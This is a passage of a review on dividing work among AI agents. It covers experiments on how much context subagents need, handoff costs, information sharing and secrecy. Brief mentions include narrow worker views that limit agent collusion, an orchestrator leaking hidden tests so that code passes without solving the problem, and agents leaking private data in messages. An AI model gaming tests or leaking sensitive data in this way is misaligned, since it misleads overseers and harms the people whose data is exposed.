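The inserted background helped with only one of the three questions. Most paragraphs about following the treatment were already clear, and the additions made them more confusing. With only 50 answers for each of the first two questions, the differences are also uncertain. The examples helped with all three because the questions alone often did not make clear what sort of answer the developers wanted. A worker might report that participants had followed the treatment well but leave out the figures in the next sentence, and an example that included figures corrected this.

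Reppert and colleagues do not say how many hours the repairs took, but they describe considerable work. For the questions about participants, they tried six changes to the first version, and some combinations did worse than simpler ones. They also trained separate models to choose paragraphs. Two contractors each wrote answers for the medical papers, and someone at Ought usually had to revise them substantially to produce the correct answers. Some of this effort was reusable, since the best method for the medical trials also worked best on the language-processing papers. However, 40 of the 135 answers about adherence to treatment were still wrong. In 12 of them, the model reported information the paper did not contain, compared with six in the first version.

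A laboratory doing new research could not copy this procedure exactly, because it would not know the right answers in advance, though it could sometimes check a result by experiment. It would also have to protect the record of calls, which holds every instruction and reply in one place and might amount to most of the recipe.

### Telling a worker what to look for

Missing context harms some subtasks more than others. A worker needs some indication of what matters to choose which details of a novel to keep, but it can look up a date without being told what the date is for.

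Wu and colleagues informally tested whether giving workers a question made the final summary more likely to answer it, using questions about books and film scripts. They built 100 trees of summaries in the usual way and another 100 in which every worker also received the question. The final summary clearly answered the question in 10 of the first set and 29 of the second. Workers had the same passages in both cases, so the difference came from knowing what to look for. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers judged the answers themselves and many questions seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied.

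The added question made the workers more useful, but it also revealed the purpose of the whole project to all of them. Wu and colleagues did not try a vaguer instruction, such as to note any change in how two characters treat each other, which might have kept some of the benefit while revealing less.

Their model could also supply context that nobody had given it. When it summarised a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, it added characters who appear only in the later books. The researchers then gave it a Harry Potter book with many of the names changed, including Voldemort's. The model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", evidently because it recognised the story from its training. A secret method would not be in the training data, but published work on similar methods probably would be, so changing a few names might not hide much.

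The models in these experiments lacked some context only because they could not read enough at once. GPT-3 was limited to 2,048 tokens, about three pages. Researchers have since tested far stronger models that can read a whole book, so whoever splits the work can now choose what to withhold.

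## When splitting a task helps or hurts AI agents, 2025–2026

The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether splitting a task still helps when a model can read the whole task. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab split a puzzle into more than a million single moves, and a small language model got every one right. Two researchers at Stanford University found that single agents usually did at least as well as teams on questions that require several facts, when both had the same limit on reasoning.

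### A million moves without an error

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In tests from 2025, language models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more. Each move is easy, but a model that makes one mistake per 1,000 moves has practically no chance of making a million moves without an error.

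Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Their system, MAKER, asks for the same move several times and treats each answer as a vote. It stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

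1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.999, a lead of two votes gives about a 35 per cent chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. A lead of three votes, which MAKER used, raises this to 99.9 per cent. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works best when the task is split into very small pieces. Two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, which is likely for one move but much less likely for a long series of moves. The expected cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves each worker makes.

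Voting also worked because the model rarely repeated a mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, MAKER threw out replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because they often came from confused reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some workers read the list backwards and tried to move a disk onto one buried at the bottom of a stack.

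Each of the million workers saw only the previous move from the puzzle's history, but its prompt also contained the rules, the goal, a worked example with three disks, and the position of all 20 disks. The prompt also gave a procedure for solving the entire puzzle: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move with another disk.

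The workers could have done the job with much less information. A program could have kept track of the disks and made every move of the smallest disk, just over half the total. For each remaining move, it could have shown a worker the top disks on the two pegs without the smallest disk and asked which was smaller. Workers would then have learned almost nothing about the puzzle, and they could not have misread the stacks. As with Ought's lambda calculus, this is possible because someone has already specified the whole procedure.

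Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and their main experiment tested only the former. In a preliminary experiment, agents also chose how to split multiplications of five- and six-digit numbers. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit problems and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones, but multiplication, like the puzzle in the main experiment, has a well-known method. The researchers suggest that giving each worker a narrow view could make AI systems easier to audit and collusion between agents harder. The puzzle experiment did not test this, since every worker knew the whole procedure.

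### One agent against a team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a mathematical argument against teams. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that members of a team write from that context. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here, I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely cities and the context shows which one. The context then carries two bits of information about the answer. A message that only rules out two of the cities carries one bit, and its reader can only guess between the other two.

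Rewriting information cannot add to it, a result known as the data processing inequality. An agent with the full context could write the message itself and then do whatever an agent that reads only the message would do, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than that agent's. The two rates are equal if the message leaves out only irrelevant material. The argument assumes that the agent with the full context uses it perfectly, however long it is.

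Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require chaining several facts, such as which river flows through the birthplace of a museum's architect. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limits on reasoning tokens. In the step-by-step team, a planner divided the question into steps, workers did one step each in sequence, and another model call combined the results. In the debating team, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other's answers. The table shows average accuracy over all models and questions.

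| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Step-by-step team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little. That limit is too low for useful reasoning, and the step-by-step team running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded it, using about 300 tokens while the single agent used 84. With more tokens, the single agent beat the step-by-step team by 3.9 points, though the debating team nearly matched the single agent.

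The result does not show what happens when workers lack context, because each worker in the step-by-step team received the original question, the full plan, the results of earlier steps and its own instruction. It lacked only the reasoning that other workers left out of their results. Isolating workers lowered accuracy in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. Isolation might also have widened the gap here, but only a comparison that varies how much context workers receive could show this.

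Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 questions both as a single agent and as a team. Only the single agent was right on 124 of them, and only the team was right on 72. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent's and more often drifted from the question, which may explain its mistakes. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The team's wider search helped on the 72 questions that only it got right, where the single agent had often considered too few possibilities.

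Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when an agent cannot make good use of its context. They replaced some of the written reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with random tokens before it answered. With 30 per cent replaced, the single agent was right 24.3 per cent of the time and the step-by-step team 21.7 per cent. With 70 per cent replaced, the team did better, at 22.5 per cent against 20.0. But the single agent stayed ahead when the researchers instead deleted 70 per cent of the reasoning or added irrelevant sentences.

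### Weighing a long context against a handoff

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. An agent that does a whole task alone accumulates a long context, which makes it more likely to err. Handing the work to a fresh agent shortens the context but loses information. Splitting helps when the errors it avoids outweigh those the handoffs cause.

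To compare the two, let ε(c) be the probability that a step fails when the worker's context is c tokens long. The per-step loss is

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)).

For small error rates, the loss is almost the same as the error rate. For example, a 1 per cent chance of failure gives a loss of 0.01005. The logarithm is useful because losses add up. If steps fail independently and the total loss is G, the chance that every step succeeds is e^(−G).

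The handoff cost h is the extra loss from starting with a summary instead of the full history, after allowing for the benefit of a shorter context. To measure it, researchers can run the same steps from each starting point, compare the losses, and correct for the difference in context length.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time, using plausible guesses for the numbers. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds k = 400, and a summary has s = 300. The loss is g(c) = 0.002 + λc, where the slope λ is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per token, and each handoff adds h = 0.02.

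A single agent has 1,400 tokens in its context at the first transaction and a loss of 0.009. By the 22nd, it has 9,800 tokens and a loss of 0.051. If a fresh agent handled each transaction after the first, it would see only the instructions, a summary and one transaction, 1,700 tokens in all. Its loss would be 0.0105, and the handoff would add 0.02, for a total of 0.0305.

The single agent's loss first exceeds 0.0305 at the 12th transaction. From then on, each fresh agent does better than the single agent would have done, but the chain still has to make up for its earlier handoffs. It comes out ahead overall when the number of transactions is greater than

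2(h + λs)/(λk) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5.

The crossover is therefore at 22 transactions, where both arrangements have about a 52 per cent chance of finishing without an error.

Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. For a long ledger, the best number of transactions per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), or 4.5 here, so each agent should handle four or five. The model gives these chances of completing a 100-transaction ledger without an error.

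| Transactions per agent | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% |
| 100 (no handoffs) | 0.002% |

With five transactions per agent, splitting also pays off much sooner, from a ledger of eight transactions.

If a longer context does not cause more errors, λ is zero and splitting never helps, however long the ledger is. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion, and their questions were short enough to make it a reasonable approximation. At the other extreme, MAKER had so many handoffs that even a 0.00001 chance of failure at each one would cut the chance of success to about 1 in 36,000. It succeeded because each worker passed on the complete position of the disks, which, apart from the previous move, is all the next worker needs to know about the past.

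Most tasks have no such compact and complete description, so someone has to decide how long a summary should be. A longer summary leaves out less, but it also adds to the next agent's context. If each agent does one step, the best length is the point where

−h′(s) = λ,

meaning that one more token reduces the handoff cost by exactly as much as it raises the loss from a longer context. Suppose h = 6/s, so that a 300-token summary costs 0.02 and a 600-token one costs 0.01. The best length is then about 1,095 tokens. An agent that does five steps carries the summary through all of them, so each token costs five times as much and the best length falls to about 490. A laboratory that wanted to reveal less could make its summaries shorter still, but it would have to accept more errors.

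### What a message leaves out

Length alone does not determine what a handoff loses. Anchan and Sen cite a formula from the first version of a paper by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. If H is the full history, M the message and Y the correct answer, the message loses

I(Y; H | M).

This is the information about the answer that someone could still gain from the history after reading the message. Because the message comes from the history, this quantity equals I(Y; H) − I(Y; M). In the four-city example, the history carries two bits and the message carries one, so the message loses one bit.

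When a ledger entry refers to an earlier one only by number, the next agent may need a detail that the handoff summary left out. For example, "release hold 17" means that an amount set aside earlier should return to the account, but only the earlier entry gives the amount. If it could be any of 100 equally likely sums and the summary omits it, the handoff loses 6.6 bits and the next agent has a 1 per cent chance of guessing correctly. If the summary includes the amount, the loss for this entry is zero, even if everything else is left out.

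If an entry records a deposit of 250, however, an agent can work out how much the balance changes without any summary, so success on deposits doesn't show whether a handoff passes on the right context. Only entries that depend on earlier ones can test that.

The formula assumes a reader who makes the best possible use of the message. Anchan and Sen's handoff cost measures how often real agents succeed, so the two quantities are similar but not equal. A real agent may overlook the amount of hold 17 even when the summary includes it.

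In a later version of their paper, Ao and colleagues show that two equally short and accurate messages can differ greatly in usefulness. In their example, a service centre has enough staff for 11 of 12 appointments and needs an outside provider for the twelfth. A worker who has read the list of providers for one appointment can report, with a single yes or no, either whether a particular provider is available or whether anyone on the list is. The coordinator can complete the plan at once after a yes to the first question, but after a yes to the second still has to open that list to find the provider.

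They also tested whether a reviewer could fix a plan made from incomplete reports. An AI planner got five of eight such assignments right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while one that could open the original records got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 more records. Eight cases are few, but a calculation showed that the planner had already made the best choices its reports allowed, so rethinking the same reports could not have improved its expected score. For a secretive laboratory, opening the original records has the same drawback as letting an isolated agent read the experiment logs.

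### A test on 100 ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested their theory with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. They first put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers rose only from 5.5 to 6.0 per cent, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5 per cent. Most of those replies still contained the correct number, so the model could do the arithmetic but often failed to follow an instruction from much earlier in its context.

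The main test used ledgers with six kinds of entry, including fees, holds, releases of holds, and reversals of earlier payments. Each release or reversal identified the earlier entry, three to 12 places back, only by its number. A single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the split version, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, all open holds, and the numbers and amounts of the last 12 transactions.

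To measure how much accuracy was lost in the handoff, the researchers used a separate set of 100 ledgers. The model processed 12 transactions and then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. They left fees out of the scoring because each fee is a percentage of the balance, so one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

| Average length of note | Errors per transaction | Handoff cost h |
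|---|---|---|
| 137 tokens | 3.2% | 0.077 |
| 183 tokens | 2.0% | 0.036 |
| 255 tokens | 1.8% | 0.015 |

Agents that continued the same conversation made errors on 5.2 per cent of transactions, more than agents that started from a note, at every note length tested. The estimated handoff penalty is still positive because an agent with such a short context should have made even fewer errors. The penalty falls as the notes get longer, as expected, but the estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the middle note length runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true penalty could be zero.

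The harm from a long context was much clearer. The single agent's error rate on all kinds of transaction rose from 2.7 per cent when the context was below 2,000 tokens to 71 per cent when it was above 36,000. Anchan and Sen used these measurements to predict how often each arrangement would complete a ledger with every scored transaction right and every balance passed on correctly. They compared these predictions with the results on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

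| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Splitting did better at all three lengths, and the predictions were within nine points of the results. With 20 transactions, the split version also reached the exact final balance 64 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for the unsplit version. The figures were 18 and 4 per cent with 50 transactions, and 10 and 0 per cent with 100.

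The split version also cost less to run on long ledgers. With 100 transactions, the single agent processed about two million input tokens per ledger because it reread its growing conversation at every step, while the split version processed about 200,000. Both produced about 10,000 output tokens. Splitting had greatly increased the work for Ought's participants, but people, unlike the single agent, do not have to reread everything at every step.

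The test is good evidence that splitting can help a small model on a long, repetitive task, but weaker evidence for the theory's exact predictions. The calculated crossover, where the advantage switches between splitting and not splitting, was at 10 transactions, with a plausible range from 6 to 27. The shortest ledger had 20, so the experiment did not test where the switch occurs. The researchers also finalized how to calculate the predictions only after all the runs were complete.

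The notes were unusually easy to write well. Agents had to list exactly the last 12 transactions, and no entry referred back further than that, so the note's designer knew in advance everything a later agent could need. In research, people usually can't predict which failed runs will matter later. Anchan and Sen give no separate error rate for the entries that refer back, so it is unclear how often agents failed to pass on or use an amount.

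Each agent needed to see little of the ledger, which is encouraging for a secretive laboratory. Agents in the middle of 100 transactions each saw only their own five and a short note about the recent past, and still got about 97 per cent of the scored transactions right. However, the task of reconciling a ledger was not hidden from them, and they had all the rules for it.

### A split designed by an expert

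In the ledger test, the researchers could split the work every five transactions without much thought, but other tasks have better and worse places to split. Anchan and Sen describe an example from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which a model must work through several investors' transactions scattered among long tables of prices. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered the whole question several times and took the most common answer. An expert then designed a split in which separate agents extracted the data and did the calculations for each investor, and a fixed program coordinated them. This raised GPT-5's score to 96.5 and the cost by only 16 per cent, from $478 to $555.

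The expert had divided the task where little information needs to cross, since one investor's later transactions depend on that investor's earlier ones but not on what another investor did. Wentworth considered this kind of interface rare, and someone who understood the whole task had to find it. Systems that organised their own teams of agents improved the score by at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. Many of them in effect collected several answers to the whole task instead of dividing it.

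Even the expert's split did little for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b improved from 26.1 to 36.1, and the older GPT-4o only from 22.1 to 22.6. Anchan and Sen's theory could explain this, because it holds that a fresh context removes the errors caused by length, but a worker that often fails with a short context will keep failing.

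## How much context AI subagents need, 2025–2026

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much context a subagent needs by varying the context and keeping everything else the same. It used 50 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants that requires searching the web, reading files and combining what they find. The orchestrator in this system can only start a subagent or submit a final answer, so it relies on subagents to search and open files. For each subagent, it writes an instruction, selects material from the work so far, and chooses the tools and the model. The subagent sees nothing else, and returns a short summary with any files or error messages.

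The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which subagents received only the instruction and another in which they also received the orchestrator's entire context. All three used the same subagent model, tools and standing instructions.

| What the subagent received | Level 1, of 19 | Level 2, of 27 | Level 3, of 4 | All 50 | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 86% |
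| Instruction and whole history | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 84% |
| Instruction and selected history | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) | 96% |

Ruan and colleagues printed percentages, not counts, for GAIA's three levels of difficulty. Their figures fit 19, 27 and 4 questions (89.47 per cent, for example, is 17 out of 19), and these counts give overall scores of 84, 84 and 92 per cent. Two of the three printed averages are therefore too high. The version with the selected history got four more of the 50 questions right than either of the others. If two equally good versions differed on only four questions, all four would favour the selected history one time in 16, so the result is suggestive at best.

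Subagents given only the instruction, with no history, still got 42 questions right, which is the more interesting result for a secretive laboratory. However, the orchestrator had read the question and every earlier result, and could put any of this into the instruction. Ruan and colleagues blamed this version's failures on missing details from earlier steps, so the orchestrator evidently sometimes left out details the subagents needed.

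The whole history includes everything in the selection, so by Tran and Kiela's argument, a subagent that used the history perfectly would do at least as well with it as with the selection. Ruan and colleagues think the irrelevant parts of the history hurt performance.

Other work supports the idea that a small, well-chosen part of the history can be enough. *ContextRender* (2026) describes a program that uses the dependencies between an agent's steps to decide which earlier results to show it. In one task, an agent settling a shared dinner bill needed an email address at step 18 that it had looked up at step 8. A program that kept only the last few steps would have dropped the address. With about 6,000 tokens of history, agents using *ContextRender* did about as well as agents with the full history, or better, and cost 10 to 32 per cent less. They also outperformed agents using the other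 trimming methods tested.

Removing only unrelated work saves less. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) used a model to label which earlier steps each step of a recorded task depended on. Dropping the history of unrelated subtasks would have saved 8 per cent of the input tokens in the shortest task and 33 per cent in the longest. The paper calculated these savings from recordings, so it does not show whether agents would have worked as well with the shorter context.

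### Orchestrators that brief badly

To choose context for a subagent, a model must know what the subagent lacks, and models often judge this poorly. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave models questions about long documents and two tools, one to read a chosen stretch of the document and one to start a fresh copy of the model with any instruction the model wrote. Alibaba's Qwen3.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 started copies only occasionally. Sometimes they tried to read the whole document themselves, even when it was longer than their stated limit. At other times they passed the original question unchanged to a subagent, which gave it the whole task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sensibly assigned stretches of the document to different subagents, but it started so many that a test of 100 questions used up $300, and it then overcounted.

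Sandlund trained the small Qwen model on worked examples of good splits. One training question was how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper noun than without. A subagent that reads only part of a section cannot tell whether the section qualifies. It has to return both tallies for each section so that another agent can add them up and compare the totals. The orchestrator must work this out from the question and tell the subagents. They could count the sentences without knowing that anyone will compare the tallies, although in this experiment every agent also received some background on the task.

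After training, agents that could each hold only 8,000 tokens were competitive with GPT-5.4, which read the whole document. On a test that involves counting and comparing many small items, the trained agents scored 54 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 67 per cent for documents of 20,000 tokens. At 80,000 tokens, the agents scored 56 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 54. Sandlund describes the two as equally strong above 40,000 tokens, which is roughly right, although the agents were nine points behind at 160,000 and there were only 30 questions at each length. On another test, the agents' score for finding a document's most common words fell from 100 to 18 per cent as documents grew from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens, because they combined results in a way that lost information.

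A clear written description of each piece also helps. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to use a file of reusable instructions for a particular kind of job. The agent could read the file and do the job itself, or start a subagent that saw the file and whatever input the main agent sent. Most of the files that people had written did not specify what a worker should receive or return. With these files, every model did at least as well working in one context as it did using subagents. When the researchers made files that set out a procedure and specified its inputs and outputs, subagents did better, and smaller models gained the most.

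The second set of files comes close to describing self-contained subtasks. But the researchers produced these files from successful attempts at the same tasks, and could do so for only 64 of the 87 test tasks. Like Ought's repairs to Elicit, this method needs tasks that someone has already solved, so it suits routine jobs better than new research.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested only the briefing step. In each of 110 scenarios, a model received descriptions of two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information, and had to give each role exactly the pieces that role needed. Any omission or unnecessary piece counted as failure. The average pass rate of 33 models was 17.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 62.0 per cent, while two models from the later GPT-5.6 series scored 42.7 and 35.7 per cent.

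The models left out the shared background for 12 to 45 per cent of the roles that needed it, depending on how the roles were arranged. When they assigned the pieces by number, they also gave roles an average of 2.2 unnecessary pieces per scenario. Sun and colleagues never ran the workers, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes would have spoiled the work. The rates are still high enough to justify checking any briefings a model writes for a laboratory.

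### Taking away the shared record

Subagents may also not know what other agents have found. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two agents worked on the same task without an orchestrator. Both saw the whole task, and each submitted a complete solution. They shared a list of who was doing what and a running record of findings, failed approaches and finished parts, and they could copy files from that record.

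The researchers removed one feature at a time and tested the pair on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The table shows the pair's speed relative to a single agent using the same model.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.54 times as fast | 2.02 times as fast |
| Direct messages instead of the shared record | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Results shared only when a part was finished | 0.98 | 0.93 |
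| No view of what the other agent was doing | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Without the shared record, two agents were hardly faster than one, but accuracy fell much less. Replacing the record with direct messages lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. The largest drop in the experiment was 3.3 points, when Opus 5.5 could not see what the other agent was doing. With GPT-6 Astra, the full system solved 85 per cent of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. Each score was based on 60 solutions (ten tasks, three runs and two solutions per task in each run), so a difference of 3 points is about two solutions and could easily be due to chance.

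Accuracy probably held up because an agent that could see the whole task could redo any work it had not heard about. In one run of the full system, two agents began adjusting the same dimensions of an optical device. One noticed the other's entry in the record, stopped its search and went back to another part of the design. Without the record, both would probably have finished the same search, wasting one agent's time.

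A laboratory might accept this waste to keep its agents apart. But Mao and colleagues never hid the task, so their results don't show that accuracy would hold up if the laboratory also did that. The laboratory would also have to protect the shared record, like Elicit's record of calls, because it averages under 15,000 tokens by the end of a task and would be easy to copy.

Mao and colleagues also ran AOrchestra on these ten tasks, where its selected context gave no advantage over a single agent. With GPT-6 Astra, it solved 70.0 per cent, against 71.7 per cent for a single agent. With Opus 5.5, it solved 76.7 per cent, against 81.7 per cent. The differences are again small for so few tasks, but they are a reason not to expect the gain on GAIA to carry over to stronger models and longer tasks.

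### When each agent holds different facts

An orchestrator can select context well only if it knows what context is available. Some experiments prevent this by giving each agent facts that no other agent has. In one such puzzle, four agents must choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. They all know that Central Depot has modern loading equipment and is near a highway. One agent also knows that Bayview Warehouse has lost half its roof, another that flooding threatens Central Depot's foundations, another that Central Depot's generator is destroyed, and the last that only Hilltop Storage has a full staff. Anyone with all these facts would choose Hilltop.

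*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports a discussion of the choice among four copies of a small Qwen model. Two never mentioned information that only they had, and all four settled on Bayview. After the researchers trained the model for this kind of work, the agents took the news about the generator into account and chose Hilltop.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions built from experiments on people. Each agent in a group has only some of the facts and does not know that the others have different information. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents given all the facts.

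The agents could usually combine the facts once they had shared them. On 18 of the puzzles, groups using GPT-4.1 were right 3.7 per cent of the time, but this rose to 92.6 per cent when the researchers put everything each agent knew into its first message. A lighter rule, which required agents to share one or two facts at a time and give a reason against the favourite option, raised the score to 80.0 per cent. Telling agents to share everything helped less, raising GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 46.7 per cent on three of the puzzles. On those three, human groups were right 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts.

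The 50-point gap is close to a worst case, because Li and colleagues wrote the puzzles so that the shared facts favour a wrong answer. They also screened most of the puzzles, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more natural material, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. For each question, they identified a minimal set of facts needed to answer it. A single model received the whole set. In the team version, each participant received one fact, and a coordinator questioned them one at a time before deciding. Averaged over eight models, the team's success rate was 22.9 points lower than the single model's. It fell another 19.9 points when participants had to find their fact in a passage of the original text. The comparison somewhat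 favours the single model, because the researchers used only questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly at least once with all the facts.

The results depended heavily on how well the coordinator asked questions. In one set of finance problems, a single participant held all but one of the facts. The coordinator knew this participant's general subject but not which facts it held, and often asked about only some of them. Having every participant respond to the whole problem in turn beat using the coordinator by 31.4 points, compared with 17.8 points when each participant held one fact. The researchers then added the topics of the participant's facts to the coordinator's question and asked for a report on each, which cut the coordinator's extra disadvantage by more than half. The topics revealed none of the facts, so a coordinator may need only a list of the topics its workers have facts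 about.

Park and colleagues also varied the maximum length of messages. On two sets of legal questions, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, and raising it to 256 brought no further gain. 128 tokens is about 95 words, slightly more than fit into the 400 characters Ought had suggested for people. Each of these messages had to carry only one necessary fact, and the right limit will differ for other kinds of work.

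Giving context to the wrong worker lowered the team's success rate. On tax questions in which one participant again held nearly all the facts, the team succeeded 69.7 per cent of the time. When Park and colleagues gave source text to the participants that had no necessary fact, success fell to 22.5 per cent, even though the necessary facts were still available to the team. Success recovered to 68.9 per cent when they deleted those participants' messages before the final decision.

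Some tasks remain difficult even when agents exchange information freely. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for computing problems, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the success rate was 15 to 49 per cent lower for two agents than for one. With 50 or more agents, none of the three models tested succeeded on problems in which every agent needs data from every other. Liu and colleagues concluded that agents gather enough information but cannot combine it, which seems to contradict HiddenBench. The tasks may explain the difference, because choosing a warehouse is easy once agents have all the facts, while sorting a long list is still hard. The evidence is also indirect. On the simplest problems, Liu and colleagues took nearly correct answers as a sign that agents had the information, but an agent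 can come close with some of the data missing.

### Leaving things out to save effort or to keep a secret

In most of these experiments, there was no reason to hide the whole task from a worker. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the situation of a laboratory that has such a reason, because it used access controls to keep the worker from opening the full requirements. A planner could read them but not change any code. An executor could write and run code, but had only a short brief and the planner's messages. A verifier then compared the work with the requirements.

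On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the team scored 0.5 points more on average than one agent with full access, a difference that could be due to chance. The team was 15.7 points ahead on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had done worst, but 7 to 10 points behind on the three fifths where the single agent had done best. Some of this pattern is an artefact, because Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks by the same scores they then compared. A task on which the single agent was unlucky would fall into the lowest group and make the team look better.

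*Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses other TeamBench runs, with six models and 28 tasks. Teams scored 13.4 points higher than a single agent without access to the requirements. They passed 36.0 per cent of the tasks, against 31.1 per cent for a single agent with full access, a difference that could again be due to chance. An executor that cannot open the requirements can therefore do about as well as an agent that can, if a planner explains them.

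However, the planner's messages contained, on average, 79 per cent of the key terms in the requirements. Only 24 per cent appeared in the executor's commands and their results, although the executor may have used others without repeating them. The access controls protected the file, but the planner passed on most of the file's important content, so a laboratory would have to control the messages as well.

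TeamBench did not penalize the planner for sharing too much, because it scores only whether the work passes. None of the experiments here that ran the workers penalized showing them sensitive information. An orchestrator that selects context for efficiency leaves out long or distracting material, but it may still pass on secrets that are short and relevant. *MNC* (2026) gives the example of arranging a meeting, where agents know why each person is busy but the coordinator needs only a time when everyone is free. An efficient briefing might well include "Anna is in hospital until Friday", while a discreet one would say only that Anna is free from Saturday.

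Sun and colleagues counted unnecessary information as an error, but they weighted harmless and damaging information equally. In one damaging case they describe, an orchestrator shows a programmer the hidden tests for a piece of code, and the programmer can then write code that passes those tests without solving the problem.

Researchers have mostly measured secrecy in separate tests, with personal data as the secret. *AgentLeak* (2026) reports privacy violation rates of 68.8 per cent in messages between agents and 27.2 per cent in final outputs, across almost 5,000 runs covering health, finance, law and business. Checking only the final outputs would have missed most of the violations. A leaked medical record is also easier to detect than a leaked research method, because a worker might infer the method from individually harmless details.

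## Which parts of research have been handed to separate agents

Most tasks in the experiments so far had a known answer or a test that the work had to pass. Research often has neither. It involves searching the literature, choosing a hypothesis, building and running an experiment, interpreting the result and deciding what to try next, and some of these steps are easier to separate than others. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether removing near-duplicate texts from its training data makes a model better at arithmetic. An agent can keep the machines running while knowing almost nothing about the project, but an agent that has to respond to a disappointing result needs to know nearly everything about it.

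### Searching the literature

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a team of agents that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the search and starts three to five subagents at once. Each searches independently and returns its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further. Once the report is finished, another agent matches its claims to their sources.

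On Anthropic's own test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The team succeeded because the question can be divided by company. An agent looking up one company's board does not need to know about the other companies or what the list is for.

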